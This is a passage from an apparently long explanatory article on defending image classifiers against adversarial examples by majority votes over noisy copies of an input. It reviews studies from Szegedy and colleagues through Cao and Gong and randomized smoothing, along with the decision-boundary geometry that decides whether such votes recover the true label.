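# Voting over noisy copies of an input as a defence against adversarial examples

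## Background: adversarial examples, random noise and majority votes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. One defence is to make many copies of the input, add fresh random noise to each, run the classifier on all of them and return the most common label. Although the noise changes the input more than the attack did, researchers reported in 2017 that this vote often recovers the true label, and Cao and Gong (2017) built a defence on it in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*.

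Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, but the problem is older. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters from 2004. The problem remains unsolved. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks are still far less robust than human vision. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that slightly altered images still mislead the vision-language models that companies had in production in 2026.

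### Images as points, classifiers as divisions of space

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a list of brightness values, one per pixel, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space. Researchers in this field often use two collections of small images. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains 70,000 handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 pixels and so 784 coordinates. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* (Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton) contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and so 3,072 coordinates.

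A classifier f gives every point in this space one label from a fixed list. It thereby divides the space into regions, one per label, and the surface where the label changes is the decision boundary. An attack, in this picture, moves a point from one region into another. (When f serves as the component that a voting scheme queries again and again, it goes by the name of base classifier.)

The regions cover the whole space, where the vast majority of points look like static to a person. They are also much bigger than the sets of real pictures inside them. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of images that a CIFAR-10 network assigns to a given class with more than 90 per cent confidence. By one measure of effective dimension, this set spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. The natural images of a class span about 10 by the same measure and about 20 by another. They conclude that any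 image lies very close to the region of every class, which would explain why a tiny change is enough to move an image into another class's region.

### How to measure a small change

Take a clean input x with true label y. A second input x' is an adversarial example if it lies close to x and f(x') differs from y. "Close" needs a measure, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three in common use:

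- L0 counts how many coordinates differ (for colour images, usually how many pixels).
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate.

The same alteration can be large on one measure and small on another. Turning one MNIST pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 in L0, L2 and L∞. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.03, about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 0.84 and an L∞ distance of 0.03. Most people would notice the single white pixel sooner. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. Researchers use them because there is no automatic way to check that a person would still give x' the true label.

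An attack can be targeted, meaning that it aims for one particular wrong label, or untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. Many attacks of both kinds look for the smallest change to the input that causes the error. Since going further would only add distortion, these minimum-distortion attacks usually end just past the decision boundary, which matters a great deal for voting.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only the final label. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls somewhere in between. Hiding the model gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input that fools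 one model tends to fool others too. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner treat white-box access as a realistic assumption as well as a cautious one.

### Aimed changes and random changes

White-box access helps an attacker mainly by letting them compute gradients. For each coordinate of the input, the gradient shows which direction of slight change would push the classifier towards an error, and how strongly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that when the input has many dimensions, tiny changes that all push the output the same way add up to a large change in the output.

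Random noise is not coordinated in this way, so some of its changes to the input help the attacker and others hinder the attack. Along any fixed direction, these changes cancel on average.

Szegedy and colleagues compared crafted changes with random noise on MNIST. For each of two small networks, they computed a change to each training image that would fool the network. These changes had an average size of about 0.06 per pixel and reduced accuracy to zero. They then added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance than the crafted one, and neither network made any errors. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the networks erred on 4 to 5 per cent of images. In a further test with a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but about half still got the right label.

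So a network that is robust to random changes can still be vulnerable to adversarial ones. But these tests added noise to clean images, so they don't show how noise affects an image that an attacker has already altered. The success of the voting defence depends on that effect.

### The claim, stated precisely

Let x' be an adversarial example with true label y, and let η be a random perturbation that the defender draws afresh each time. Each x' + η is a noisy copy. With Gaussian noise, the usual choice, the defender adds to every coordinate an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The vote share of a label c is the probability Pr[f(x' + η) = c] that a noisy copy receives that label. Label recovery means that

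Pr[f(x' + η) = y] > Pr[f(x' + η) = c] for every other label c.

Every noisy copy still contains the attacker's change, since the noise is added on top of it. The true label can win the vote without getting more than half of it. With ten labels, a share of 0.30 is enough if the attacker's label gets 0.25 and the rest is scattered across the other eight. The vote can recover the true label at one noise level and fail at another. With almost no noise, every copy stays close to x' and keeps the wrong label. Too much noise hides the picture, and the vote goes to whatever label the classifier gives to static. Any useful noise level lies between these extremes.

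Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, treat the vote as a new classifier in its own right. Their smoothed classifier g returns, for any input x, the label with the largest vote share:

g(x) = argmax over c of Pr[f(x + ε) = c], where ε is Gaussian noise with noise level σ.

In these terms, label recovery is simply g(x') = y.

The noise in such schemes is much larger than the adversarial change. Gaussian noise in n dimensions has an L2 length close to σ√n. Cohen and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a standard size of 150,528 coordinates per image. At σ = 0.5, the noise has a length of about 194, while the adversarial changes they considered had lengths from 0.5 to 3. (An L2 length of 1 is enough to change one pixel value by 255 steps, or 1,000 of them by 8 steps each.) They suggest that the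 large random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial ones.

That image is helpful but cannot be the whole explanation, because in one simple case the noise is just as large and the vote achieves nothing. Suppose that f has two labels and a flat decision boundary, as a linear classifier does, and that x' lies a distance d past the boundary on the wrong side. Noise is as likely to push a copy towards the boundary as away from it, and some of the copies pushed towards it don't cross. The wrong label's vote share is therefore more than one half for every positive d. It equals Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If d is a tenth of σ, the wrong label gets 54 per cent. Raising σ brings the share closer to one half but never below it. Cohen and colleagues prove in general that g and f are identical for a two-label linear classifier.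 The vote can therefore recover the correct label only if the decision boundary is not flat at the scale of the noise.

### The arithmetic of voting

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a large neural network exactly, so the defender estimates them by drawing n noisy copies and counting. Suppose there are two labels, the true label has vote share p, and n is odd. The chance that the majority is correct is the sum, over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of

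C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. With three copies and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, for a total of 0.648. That is a modest gain over a single copy. With more copies it grows:

| Vote share of the true label | 1 copy | 11 copies | 101 copies | 1,001 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
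| 0.60 | 60% | 75% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 0.49 | 49% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 0.40 | 40% | 25% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The bottom half of the table mirrors the top half. At a share of 0.4, going from 11 copies to 101 reduces the defender's chance of getting the right answer from one in four to one in fifty. Adding copies makes the vote more likely to return the majority label in the neighbourhood of x', even when that label is wrong.

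The same mathematics applies to juries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* begins with the result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, about majority votes on a question with two answers. It assumes that jurors judge independently and that each is competent, meaning more likely right than wrong. Critics of the theorem tend to attack the independence assumption, since real jurors hear the same evidence and talk to each other. Here the votes are independent because the defender draws fresh noise for each copy, but that doesn't guarantee competence. Every juror is the same classifier applied to the same tampered image with different noise, and any error that the tampering causes in most of the copies is already part of p.

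When the top two labels are almost tied, as in the rows near one half, a small sample will often put the wrong one ahead. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the procedure abstain. It compares the counts of the two leading labels and returns the leader only if a fair coin would very rarely produce so uneven a split. With "very rarely" set at 0.1 per cent, a 60–40 split among 100 copies leads to an abstention, whereas 67–33 is enough for an answer. On ImageNet, at σ = 0.25, the procedure abstained on 12 per cent of ordinary test images with 100 copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. Abstaining protects only against sampling error, so if the wrong label truly has the largest share, taking more copies makes the procedure more likely to return it.

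### Three separate questions

Everything rests on the vote shares, then, and it helps to keep apart three things one might ask about them.

Anyone with a classifier and an attack can measure what surrounds an adversarial example by sampling noisy copies and counting their labels. The early theories predict different results. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. If x' sits in a small pocket inside the region of the true label, noise will move most copies out of the pocket and the vote will succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If a network really were linear across the whole reach of the noise, the vote would fail, as it does for the flat boundary. The finding that every wrong region lies close by does not decide between the two theories,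 because a region can be very near and still take up a tiny share of the neighbourhood.

Testing whether an attacker can change the surroundings requires an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. Counting labels around existing adversarial examples is not enough, because whoever made them was trying to fool f at a single point and had no reason to care about the neighbours. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume an attacker who knows the classifier, the defence and the distribution of any noise, but not the particular random draws. Keeping the draws secret does little to protect a vote, because the more copies the defender uses, the less the outcome depends on any particular draw and the easier it is to predict. They also found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on making gradients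 useless as a guide, and their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part.

A defence that has survived every known attack may still fail against the next one. Cohen and colleagues call such defences empirical and contrast them with certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. The smoothed classifier allows such a guarantee in the form of a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter its label. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label stays wrong within that distance. NIST counts this method, known as randomized smoothing, among the most promising directions against adversarial examples, and lists reduced accuracy as a drawback.

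## 2013–2017: What random probing found around adversarial examples

### Pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as pockets that random sampling rarely hits, and compared them to the rational numbers. A point picked at random on the number line is almost certainly not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to every point. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) contains a toy classifier built on this analogy. It labels a number positive if it is a positive irrational or a negative rational. A number chosen at random practically always gets the correct sign, but there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. The paper also raises the question of why training would give a neural network such a strange decision rule. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested only that deep networks are non-linear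 enough to allow it.

If the analogy were exact, voting would be a nearly perfect defence, because adding any noise to a misclassified rational number would, with probability one, make it irrational.

Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed. On their linear account, a large enough change to the input fools the classifier if it points even partly in the direction of the gradient, so the misclassified regions should be broad. They checked this on an MNIST image of a 4 with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. As they varied ε, the network's scores for the ten digits changed along nearly straight lines, and wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε, "not in fine pockets". They also argued that if adversarial examples existed only at precise, isolated points, it would be very odd for them to transfer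 between networks.

On this account, noise can do little. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of n pixels and every weight has magnitude m. An attack that moves each pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. Random noise with standard deviation σ per pixel typically shifts it by only σm√n, because most of the contributions cancel. If ε and σ are equal, the attack's shift is √n times larger, or 28 times for an MNIST image. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. These networks still mislabelled 86 and 90 per cent of adversarial examples made with ε = 0.25, compared with 89 per cent for a network trained without noise. That experiment added noise during training rather than for a vote, but the noise cancels in the same way.

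Szegedy and colleagues' data already provided some evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in very small pockets. They took the adversarial changes for three small networks and enlarged them from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, keeping the direction the same. If the pockets were very small, this should have moved the examples out the other side. Yet each network still mislabelled all of its own examples, and one network's error rate on examples made for another rose from 26 to 98 per cent.

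The two pictures conflict less than they seem to, because a region can be connected and still be rare. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a simple model in which only a few directions from a clean image lead to a wrong label within a short distance. The misclassified points form a cap around each such direction, like the area around a pole on a globe. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such a cap can take up a tiny share of the sphere, so random sampling around the clean image misses it.

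A vote, however, samples around the adversarial example x', and the cap model does not determine the outcome there. A flat decision boundary also cuts off a cap from a sphere around the clean image, and the vote fails when the boundary is flat. Finding out what surrounds x' in a real network required adding noise to adversarial examples and counting the labels the network gave the noisy copies.

### An early average over noisy copies

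Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested a method close to the voting defence three years before that defence appeared. They hoped that extra noise would push an adversarial image out of the network's "blind spots", which they at first assumed to be small and localised. They used MNIST and minimum-distortion attacks whose changes averaged between 0.08 and 0.10 per pixel. They ran the network on each image 20 times, adding fresh Gaussian noise each time, and averaged the outputs.

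In Gu and Rigazio's convolutional network (the type then standard for images), adding noise with σ = 0.1 to the input and hidden layers recovered only a little over 35 per cent of the adversarial examples and slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. Blurring the image, which involves no randomness, worked better. A wide blur cut the error on adversarial examples from 100 to 44 per cent, but raised the error on clean images from 0.9 to 4 per cent. They concluded that the blind spots were fairly large in volume and locally continuous, much as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in the same month. However, the noise used in the 35 per cent result was only about as large as the changes made by the attack.

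### Probing at many noise levels

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, varied the size of the noise systematically. They compared three classifiers:

- a logistic regression on MNIST, which is a linear classifier and gets about 7.5 per cent of clean digits wrong
- a convolutional network on MNIST, with an error of 0.8 per cent
- OverFeat, a convolutional network that came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet classification contest and takes 146,523 input values per image

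For each classifier they made 125 adversarial images. On ImageNet these came from five classes, with five photographs per class and five wrong target labels per photograph. They used a minimum-distortion attack, which traded off the size of the change against success in reaching the target label, and ran a bisection search to find the trade-off that gave the smallest successful change.

They then drew 100 noisy copies of each adversarial image, and 100 of the clean image it came from, at each noise level. They scaled the noise to the attack, so if the attacker's changes to the pixels had variance s², the noise had variance λs², with λ running from 1/32 to 32. The noise's standard deviation therefore ranged from about a sixth of that of the attacker's changes to nearly six times as large. For each copy they recorded whether the classifier returned the original label, the attacker's label or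 another label.

Tabacof and Valle found that adversarial images are not isolated points. To change the classifier's label for all of them, they needed noise considerably stronger than the distortion that had created them, especially on ImageNet. Clean images were far more stable at the same noise levels. This difference matters more for a defence than the size of the adversarial regions, because some noise can be strong enough to change the labels of many adversarial images but too weak to change those of most clean ones.

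Adversarial images varied widely around these averages, with some losing their label at the slightest noise and others keeping it at nearly every noise level. On ImageNet, when the noise was as strong as the attack (λ = 1), almost always either all 100 noisy copies of an image kept its label or all 100 changed it. On MNIST, the share of copies that kept the label varied much more smoothly.

This difference determines how much voting can help. When nearly all the copies agree, one copy gives almost the same answer as a thousand, so the defender can gain only by changing the noise level. The all-or-nothing pattern on ImageNet therefore suggests that any benefit would have come mostly from the noise rather than the voting.

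On MNIST, a small amount of noise returned more adversarial images to the correct label for the linear classifier than for the convolutional network. At high noise levels, though, a larger fraction of the linear classifier's images remained adversarial. The flat-boundary formula Φ(d/σ) roughly predicts this for images just past the boundary, although with ten labels some of the noisy copies receive other digit labels.

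Tabacof and Valle also tried noise drawn from the distribution of the attacker's pixel changes. It had the same variance as the Gaussian noise at λ = 1 but heavier tails, meaning more large values. On ImageNet it changed more labels than the Gaussian noise did, for both clean and adversarial images, but on MNIST it made little difference. So variance alone does not determine how often noise changes a label.

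They read their results as supporting Goodfellow and colleagues on the shape of adversarial regions, but not on why adversarial examples exist. If linearity were the cause, the linear classifier should have been easier to fool than the deep network on the same digits, but it seemed, if anything, more robust.

### Ten thousand neighbours of a zero

Cao and Gong started with a smaller measurement and drew a much more hopeful conclusion from it. They randomly picked one MNIST test image of a zero and attacked it with three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack, one each for minimising L0, L2 and L∞ distance. Each version produced nine adversarial examples, one for each wrong digit. The base classifier, which had the same architecture as Carlini and Wagner's, gave all 27 the label the attacker wanted.

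Around each of these images they drew 10,000 points at random and ran the classifier on every one. The points came from a hypercube, the many-dimensional equivalent of a cube:

B(x, r) is the set of all points y whose coordinates each lie between 0 and 1 and differ from the corresponding coordinates of x by at most r.

They used r = 0.3. They call r the "length" of the cube, but it is half the length of a side, since a pixel can move by r in either direction.

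Almost all of the 10,000 points around the clean zero got the label 0, as did the majority of the points around most of the adversarial versions. For most of these 27 images, the classifier was therefore wrong at the point the attacker had chosen but right at most points nearby. This was thin evidence for a general claim, because it came from one digit and one network, but it was enough to suggest a defence.

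### The voting rule and how to choose the noise

The defence, which Cao and Gong call region-based classification, needs no retraining. It takes a vote over m = 1,000 points drawn uniformly at random from the cube B(x, r). Choosing r is harder than choosing m, because a cube large enough to reach the true label's region from an adversarial example may also include regions with wrong labels around a clean image.

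Cao and Gong chose r without looking at any adversarial examples, reasoning that a defender cannot know which attack is coming. They set aside 5,000 clean images from the training data and measured the base classifier's accuracy on them. Starting from r = 0, they raised r in steps of 0.01 for as long as the vote was at least as accurate as the base classifier, and kept the last value that passed. They wanted the largest cube that would not reduce accuracy on clean images, so that an attacker would have to move as far as possible past the decision boundary.

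The rule gave r = 0.3 for MNIST and r = 0.02 for CIFAR-10. On a 0–255 brightness scale, each pixel could change by up to about 76 steps for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10. The values differ because the MNIST network tolerated more noise added to clean images. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and a network can still classify them after heavy disturbance. The CIFAR-10 network had not been trained on noisy photographs and began to lose accuracy with very little noise.

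On the test images, the vote had the same accuracy as the base classifier, 99.4 per cent on MNIST and 90.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, which is the purpose of the rule. Two other defences, one that retrains the network on adversarial examples and one that retrains it on its own softened outputs, each lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about two percentage points.

### How the vote did against each attack

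For the main test, Cao and Gong took 100 correctly classified images from each dataset and used each attack to make nine targeted adversarial examples per image. They ran the attacks against the base classifier because the vote is a count of labels and has no gradient for an attack to follow. They then tested the resulting examples on the vote. A targeted attack succeeded if the vote returned the attacker's chosen label. An untargeted attack succeeded if the vote gave at least one of the nine examples a wrong label.

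Besides the three attacks by Carlini and Wagner (CW in the table), they tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an iterated version that takes many small steps (IGSM), and JSMA, which alters one or two pixels at a time by a fixed amount. They also tested DeepFool, an untargeted attack that repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and moves towards it. Without the vote, every untargeted attack succeeded every time, and so did the targeted ones almost without exception, apart from FGSM at 38 per cent on MNIST and 72 per cent on CIFAR-10. With the vote, the success rates were as follows:

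| Attack | Distance it keeps small | Targeted, MNIST | Targeted, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, MNIST | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L2 | L2 | 0.2% | 2.6% | 19% | 16% |
| CW-L∞ | L∞ | 0.1% | 2.7% | 12% | 17% |
| CW-L0 | L0 | 19.1% | 6.3% | 95% | 41% |
| IGSM | L∞ | 0.1% | 29% | 18% | 85% |
| FGSM | L∞ | 11% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| JSMA | L0 | 53% | 78% | 98% | 100% |
| DeepFool | L2 | – | – | 34% | 20% |

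The top left of the table shows the well-known result, in which the vote cut an attack's success rate from 100 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The vote did much worse in the right-hand columns, and JSMA beat it on almost every image.

Part of the difference comes from giving the attacker nine tries. The two halves of the table also measure different things, because a targeted attack can fail without the vote returning the true label. For CW-L2 on MNIST, the targeted attack succeeded on 0.2 per cent of 900 examples, or about two, so the vote returned the attacker's label for at most two or so of the 100 images. The untargeted attack succeeded on 19 images, so for the other 17 or so the vote must have returned some third digit. The vote recovered the true label for all nine versions of 81 images and missed it for at least one version of each of the other 19. It therefore recovered the true label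 for between 81 and 98 per cent of the 900 examples, which is less often than the 0.2 per cent success rate suggests.

Among attacks that minimise the same distance, those that made smaller changes tended to succeed less often against the vote. On MNIST, the targeted CW-L0 attack altered 19 pixels on average and succeeded 19 per cent of the time, while JSMA altered 72 and succeeded 53 per cent of the time. Of the three L∞ attacks, FGSM made the largest changes and succeeded most often. Cao and Gong speculate that larger changes usually carry an image further past the decision boundary, where fewer of its neighbours have the true label. If so, the attacks that look best against the base classifier, because they change the image least, are also the easiest for the vote to undo.

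For attacks that alter few pixels, a further reason may be that noise of at most 0.3 cannot turn a pixel back from white to black, so the attacker's strokes remain visible in every noisy copy.

### Going further past the boundary

Cao and Gong tested this explanation by making attacks push images further past the decision boundary. The CW attack's confidence parameter, k, sets how far the network's score for the target label, Z_t, must exceed the highest score of any other label. At k = 0, the two scores only have to be equal, which puts the image right at the decision boundary. At k = 20, Z_t must be at least 20 points higher.

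At about k = 20, the targeted CW-L2 attack succeeded on every MNIST image despite the vote, with changes 70 per cent larger on average than at k = 0. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes twice as large as at k = 0 to succeed on every image. These figures overstate the change an attacker needs, because they use the same k for all images. When Cao and Gong searched many values of k and kept the smallest successful change for each image, the attack again succeeded every time. The average L2 change rose only from 2.01 to 2.65 on MNIST (about a third) and from 0.18 to 0.26 on CIFAR-10 (somewhat less than half).

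They also tried something cruder. Given a clean image x and an adversarial change δ, they kept the direction and stretched the change:

x'' = x + (1 + α)δ.

On MNIST, enlarging the CW-L2 changes by a quarter raised the success rate from 0.2 to 50 per cent. Doubling them raised it to its peak of 64 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ attack was the best of these attacks. It succeeded half the time with 75 per cent more distortion and peaked at 85 per cent with 180 per cent more. Beyond the peak, the success rate fell because the image passed through the target label's region into another label's.

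Some of the successes aren't adversarial examples in the strict sense, because a person could no longer read the digit correctly. Cao and Gong found several of these among the digits made with k = 20, including a 2 with the target label 9 and a 4 with the target label 0. They argue that the true success rates are therefore lower than the measured ones, but they did not count how many such cases there were. The objection is much weaker for CIFAR-10, where the changes were small.

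The vote thus made successful attacks harder but did not prevent them, and Cao and Gong had aimed for no more than that. Their attacker knew everything about the defence, including r and m, but still computed every change using only the base classifier. Later attacks such as OptMargin took the noisy neighbours into account from the start.

### Why the measurements are compatible

Most of the disagreement between Tabacof and Valle's results and Cao and Gong's disappears when the noise in both experiments is put on the same scale. On a quick reading, Tabacof and Valle found that it is hard to change an adversarial image's classification by adding noise, while Cao and Gong found that it is easy.

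A uniform random change between −r and r has a mean square of r²/3, which is 0.03 per pixel for MNIST, where r = 0.3. The CW-L2 attack changed the images by 2.01 in L2 distance, or a mean square of about 0.005 over 784 pixels. The noise variance was therefore nearly six times the attack's mean square. On CIFAR-10, r was only 0.02, but the attack was so faint that the ratio was about eleven. Both ratios lie in the upper part of the range that Tabacof and Valle explored, where they also found adversarial images losing their labels. Gu and Rigazio's 35 per cent was measured at a ratio close to one.

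The researchers also judged success by different standards. Tabacof and Valle stressed how much noise it takes to escape the adversarial region completely. A vote can succeed without a complete escape, since it can return the true label even when hundreds of the 1,000 copies still get the attacker's label.

The attacks were similar in kind, but even a modest difference in efficiency could matter. On MNIST, Tabacof and Valle's attack on the convolutional network made changes with a standard deviation of 23 brightness steps, or 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure for Cao and Gong's CW-L2 attack is about 0.07. The comparison is rough because the networks were different, but the gap is about a quarter. Cao and Gong needed only a quarter more distortion for half of their attacks to succeed against the vote.

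Cao and Gong did not test their defence on ImageNet, where adversarial regions were hardest to escape with random noise. Their best results come from MNIST, where a network can tolerate a lot of noise. Their results do not show that a network for large photographs would tolerate enough noise for the vote to work.

More recent experiments with CLIP, a model that classifies photographs by matching them with written descriptions, fit the same explanation. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) measured how far random noise moves CLIP's internal representation of an image. Weak noise, of at most 1 or 4 brightness steps per pixel, moved adversarial images less than clean ones, which they call "false stability". Only stronger noise moved the adversarial images far. Tabacof and Valle had found that clean images were more stable, but they used an attack that stops as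 soon as it succeeds. Xing and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which keeps increasing the classifier's error after it succeeds, within a limit on how much the image may change. PGD probably leaves the image much deeper inside the wrong region, where weak noise is unlikely to push it across the boundary.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) then raised the noise much further in *Beyond False Stability*. They attacked CLIP with PGD on eight image datasets, changing each pixel by up to 4 steps, which cut accuracy from 76.1 to 0.01 per cent. Random noise of up to 4 steps did not help. Noise of up to 48 steps restored accuracy on the adversarial images to 60.5 per cent but reduced accuracy on clean images to about 65 per cent. Gaussian noise of similar strength gave almost the same result, so the strength of the noise mattered more than its exact distribution.

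The 60.5 per cent figure came from a single noisy copy per image. When Malik and colleagues averaged CLIP's internal representations over ten such copies, the figure was 58.9 per cent. Averaging representations differs from counting votes, but the all-or-nothing pattern on ImageNet would suggest the same lack of gain. Like most of Cao and Gong's attacks, the attack Malik and colleagues used did not account for the noise the defender would add.

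## 2016–2024: The geometry that decides whether a vote recovers the label

Whether the vote recovers the true label depends on how far the image lies past the decision boundary and on the shape of the boundary around it. Cao and Gong suggested that the vote works when the image is only just past the boundary, because more of its neighbours then have the true label. But if the boundary is flat, more than half of the noisy copies get the wrong label, however close the image is. Several groups have since measured the boundary's shape.

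From here on, m is the depth of x' past the boundary and d is the number of coordinates. At a flat boundary, the wrong label's share is Φ(m/σ), which is more than half, so the vote can recover the true label only if the true class's region curves around x'.

### A slight curve in many dimensions

Put the boundary point nearest to x' at the origin. Let z₁ measure distance into the wrong region and let z⊥ collect the other d − 1 coordinates. Suppose that the wrong region consists of the points with

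z₁ > (κ/2)‖z⊥‖².

The curvature of the boundary is κ, and the boundary is flat when κ = 0. When κ is positive, the wrong region is a rounded bump that looks like part of a sphere of radius 1/κ near its tip, and the true region wraps around it. The adversarial example is on the axis of the bump, at z₁ = m.

A noisy copy has z₁ = m + σg, where g is a standard normal number. Its squared sideways distance is σ² times the sum of d − 1 squared standard normal numbers. That sum averages d − 1 and, when d is large, varies very little in proportion, so practically every copy ends up about σ√(d − 1) from the axis. There the boundary has receded by κ(d − 1)σ²/2. The copy keeps the wrong label only if m + σg is larger than that, so the wrong label's share is about

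Φ((m − κ(d − 1)σ²/2)/σ).

For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) at a depth of 0.1, this gives:

| Noise level σ | Wrong label's share, flat boundary | Wrong label's share, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 69% | under 1% |

A curvature of 0.01 is tiny. It corresponds to a sphere of radius 100, while the two most distant images in CIFAR-10 space, all black and all white, are only 55 apart. With d = 2 and σ = 0.1, the boundary would recede by only 0.00005, and the wrong label would keep its 84 per cent. With 3,072 coordinates it recedes by 0.15, because the noise moves the copy slightly in each of 3,071 sideways directions and every movement adds to the total. The noise moves the copy towards or away from the boundary along only one direction, and the size of that movement stays at σ however many dimensions there are.

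The wrong label loses its majority once σ exceeds √(2m/(κ(d − 1))), which is about 0.08 in this example.

A real boundary bends by different amounts in different directions, and in some it may bend the other way, so κ is replaced by the average curvature over all the sideways directions. How the curvature is spread across those directions also matters. If the same total curvature lay in a single direction, about half the copies would still get the wrong label at σ = 0.1, and more than a quarter would at σ = 0.2, because many copies would move very little in that direction.

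In this model more noise always helps, because it contains only one wrong region. A real image has other labels around it, and some of their boundaries may curve around the image instead of away from it. Take a third label whose region begins at a distance of 1 and whose boundary has the same slight curvature of 0.01, but bent towards the image. The same algebra gives that label a share of

Φ((−1 + κ(d − 1)σ²/2)/σ),

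which is 3 per cent at σ = 0.2 and 90 per cent at σ = 0.3. This applies to a clean image as much as to an adversarial one. Accuracy on clean images can therefore hold up well as the noise grows and then collapse over a narrow range.

### Why clean images withstand random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest distance from an image to the decision boundary with the distance in a random direction. They proved that for a linear classifier the random-direction distance is typically about √d times the shortest one, where d is the number of input dimensions. This is because a random step of length t moves the image only about t/√d along any fixed direction, including the most direct one to the boundary. For ImageNet networks √d is about 400, so an image can lie very close to the boundary and still keep its label under heavy noise.

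They also considered an attacker who can choose the best change, but only within a random subspace of k dimensions. This attacker needs a change √(d/k) times the smallest possible one, which is only ten times when k is 1 per cent of d. On four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with k between a hundredth and a quarter of d, the measured distances averaged within 10 per cent of this prediction.

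The proof extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Because the prediction fitted so well, and two-dimensional slices through the networks looked nearly flat, Fawzi and colleagues concluded that real boundaries have very little curvature. However, the curvature their theorem allows shrinks in proportion to k/d. At a distance of 0.1 from a clean image, the bump with κ = 0.01 meets the condition when k is a sixty-fourth of d, but exceeds the limit more than fifteenfold for a single random direction. A boundary can therefore look flat in their subspace measurements and still curve enough to decide a vote.

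In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found the smallest successful attack they could on each image. They then applied 2,000 random changes to each vulnerable clean image and checked whether any altered the label. When the random changes were up to twice as long as the attack, at least one altered the label for 0.17 per cent of test images in the median pair of classes. This rose to 2.6 per cent at up to five times the length and 41 per cent at up to ten times. For the ImageNet network ResNet50, the figure was only 2.5 per cent at up to ten times the length.

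Sutton and colleagues concluded that random noise is an inefficient way to find out whether an image is vulnerable. This result is good for a defender who uses voting, because clean images should keep their labels when noise is added. A vote also tolerates more label changes than this test does, since one changed label in 2,000 does not affect the outcome.

The 41 per cent is much higher than a flat boundary would produce. With 3,072 coordinates, a random change ten times as long as the shortest distance to a flat boundary should cross it less than once in 50 million tries. Either the attack often missed the nearest boundary point, or the boundary bends towards some of the clean images.

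Sutton and colleagues also describe an exception. If the distance to a flat boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, a constant share of the noisy copies cross the boundary. A minimum-distortion attack leaves x' roughly that close to the boundary. Noise then moves many of the copies across, but most of them cross only if the boundary is curved.

### Which way real boundaries bend

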